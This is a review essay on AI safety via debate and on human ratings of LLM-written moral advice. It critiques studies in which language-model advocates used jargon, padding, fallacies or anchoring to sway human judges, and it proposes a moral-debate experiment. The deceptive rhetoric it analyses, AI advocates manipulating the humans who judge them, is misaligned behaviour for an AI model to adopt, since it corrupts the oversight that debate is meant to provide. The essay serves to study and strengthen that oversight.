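Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, varied how AI advocates presented a case. Two language models argued about who had committed the crime in a detective story, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each gave an opening account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or anchoring (here, exploiting the influence of what the judge has already heard). They did this equally often for the correct and incorrect sides.

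The 369 judges each read one debate and named the culprit. On average, the tricks moved 8.6% of judges towards the side that used them, and the margin of error ran from about 3 to 14 points. An effect of that size would turn an even split into about 59 to 41. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, and any one of them could be due to chance.

Some of the advantage may have been legitimate. The longer speeches contained an additional supporting reason, and judges may have preferred them for that reason rather than for their length. The researchers also kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six language models and had turned none of them against the side using it. This makes the average larger than it would be for tricks chosen at random, though an advocate trained to win would also select tricks that work.

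Liu and colleagues show that a rhetorical trick can influence judges despite an opposing speech. Their design doesn't support their broader conclusion that rhetoric can do so even when the other side has the opportunity to respond, because they left the opponent's speeches exactly as they were in the original debate. His rebuttal answered a version of the argument that the judge never saw, so he could not point out a fallacy that the researchers had added after he spoke.

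There is slight evidence that a reply pointing out the trick might help. Judges who could say afterwards which side had used a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and judges may be more willing to call a speaker biased once they have rejected him. Only 30% of judges correctly identified the side that had used the trick, so most would need someone to point it out.

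The judges were right 63% of the time when the accuser of the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, although most simulated trials have found an advantage for the last speaker. The study used only four stories, each in a single order, and the real culprit may have looked guiltier in the two stories where his accuser spoke first. To settle this, the researchers would have to run each story in both orders.

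Among the judges who explained their choices, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges' attention to such evidence. Someone judging a moral argument can't follow this advice when both sides agree on the facts. She would need some other check, such as asking whether each reason would still count if it favoured the other side.

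### Moral text written by language models

Several studies have asked people to rate moral writing by AI systems that had no opponent to argue against. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023), 404 people each read one question from an advice column, with replies by the columnist and by ChatGPT, and rated ChatGPT's reply as more balanced, complete and empathetic. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those written by people.

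The second study compared AI with university undergraduates, who are not the strongest competition. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, though the differences were small and there was no significant difference in nuance.

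The Decoder's headline goes further than the ratings support. Raters judged which advice seemed more correct, but there was no independent standard for checking their judgments. A thorough and courteous answer may seem wiser than a blunt one that gives the same reasons.

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes their result to style. Their experiment used only ten pairs of texts, so a consistent difference between the students' prose and GPT-4's could have affected every comparison. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* gives GPT-4 a sample of the Ethicist columnist's writing to reduce differences in style. This is a better comparison, but a model can copy a writer's voice and still organise its reasons more neatly than the writer does.

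In *A moral Turing test*, people agreed more with moral justifications they believed were written by humans, regardless of the actual source. If judges knew that one advocate was human and the other was an AI, this preference could offset the AI's better prose. It should make little difference between two AI advocates, since both would have the same label.

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel et al., 2023) found that an early ChatGPT argued for or against sacrificing one life to save five depending on how the question was worded, and that its advice influenced people's verdicts. The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly identify both the adviser and the advice afterwards. Excluding the others probably exaggerates the influence, because people who can't recall advice are unlikely to have followed it.

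Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found similar inconsistency in models other than early ChatGPT. The models' answers to moral dilemmas changed when the researchers relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Developers have since released much more capable models, and these results don't show how consistent those are. This inconsistency matters less in a debate because the organiser assigns the sides, so the judge hears a case for each answer however the question is worded.

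### Moral debates without human judges

There seems to be no published experiment in which human judges heard two AI advocates argue a moral question. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues knew of only one AI debate experiment on subjective questions, their own group's *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), and its judge was a language model. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), AI models discuss moral dilemmas for up to four rounds and give their own verdicts, without a human judge.

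A language model may not be a good substitute for a human judge when studying order effects. Carro and colleagues report that the model judging their earlier debates tended to favour the second speaker, whereas Liu and colleagues' human judges, if anything, favoured the first.

The earlier experiment's main finding, that models argue better for positions they already favour, is a particular problem for moral debates. Even when two copies of the same model debate each other, if both lean towards one answer, the side defending it will be argued better. This could help judges find the truth on factual questions, where capable models usually lean towards the correct answer, but on moral questions it could give an advantage to whatever values the model picked up in training. Swapping the copies wouldn't help, because they share the same leaning. An organiser could instead use two models that lean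 in opposite directions and argue equally well, if she can find them.

An experiment with human judges could start from Liu and colleagues' design. Two AI advocates would argue over whether an act was wrong, and one would use a slanted description or a moving story. Some judges would read the opponent's reply to that version, and others would read a reply to the plain version. The experimenter would also vary the merits of the case, such as whether the injured person had consented. If the reply removed the effect of the slant but also made judges less responsive to consent, it would have corrected one error by causing another.
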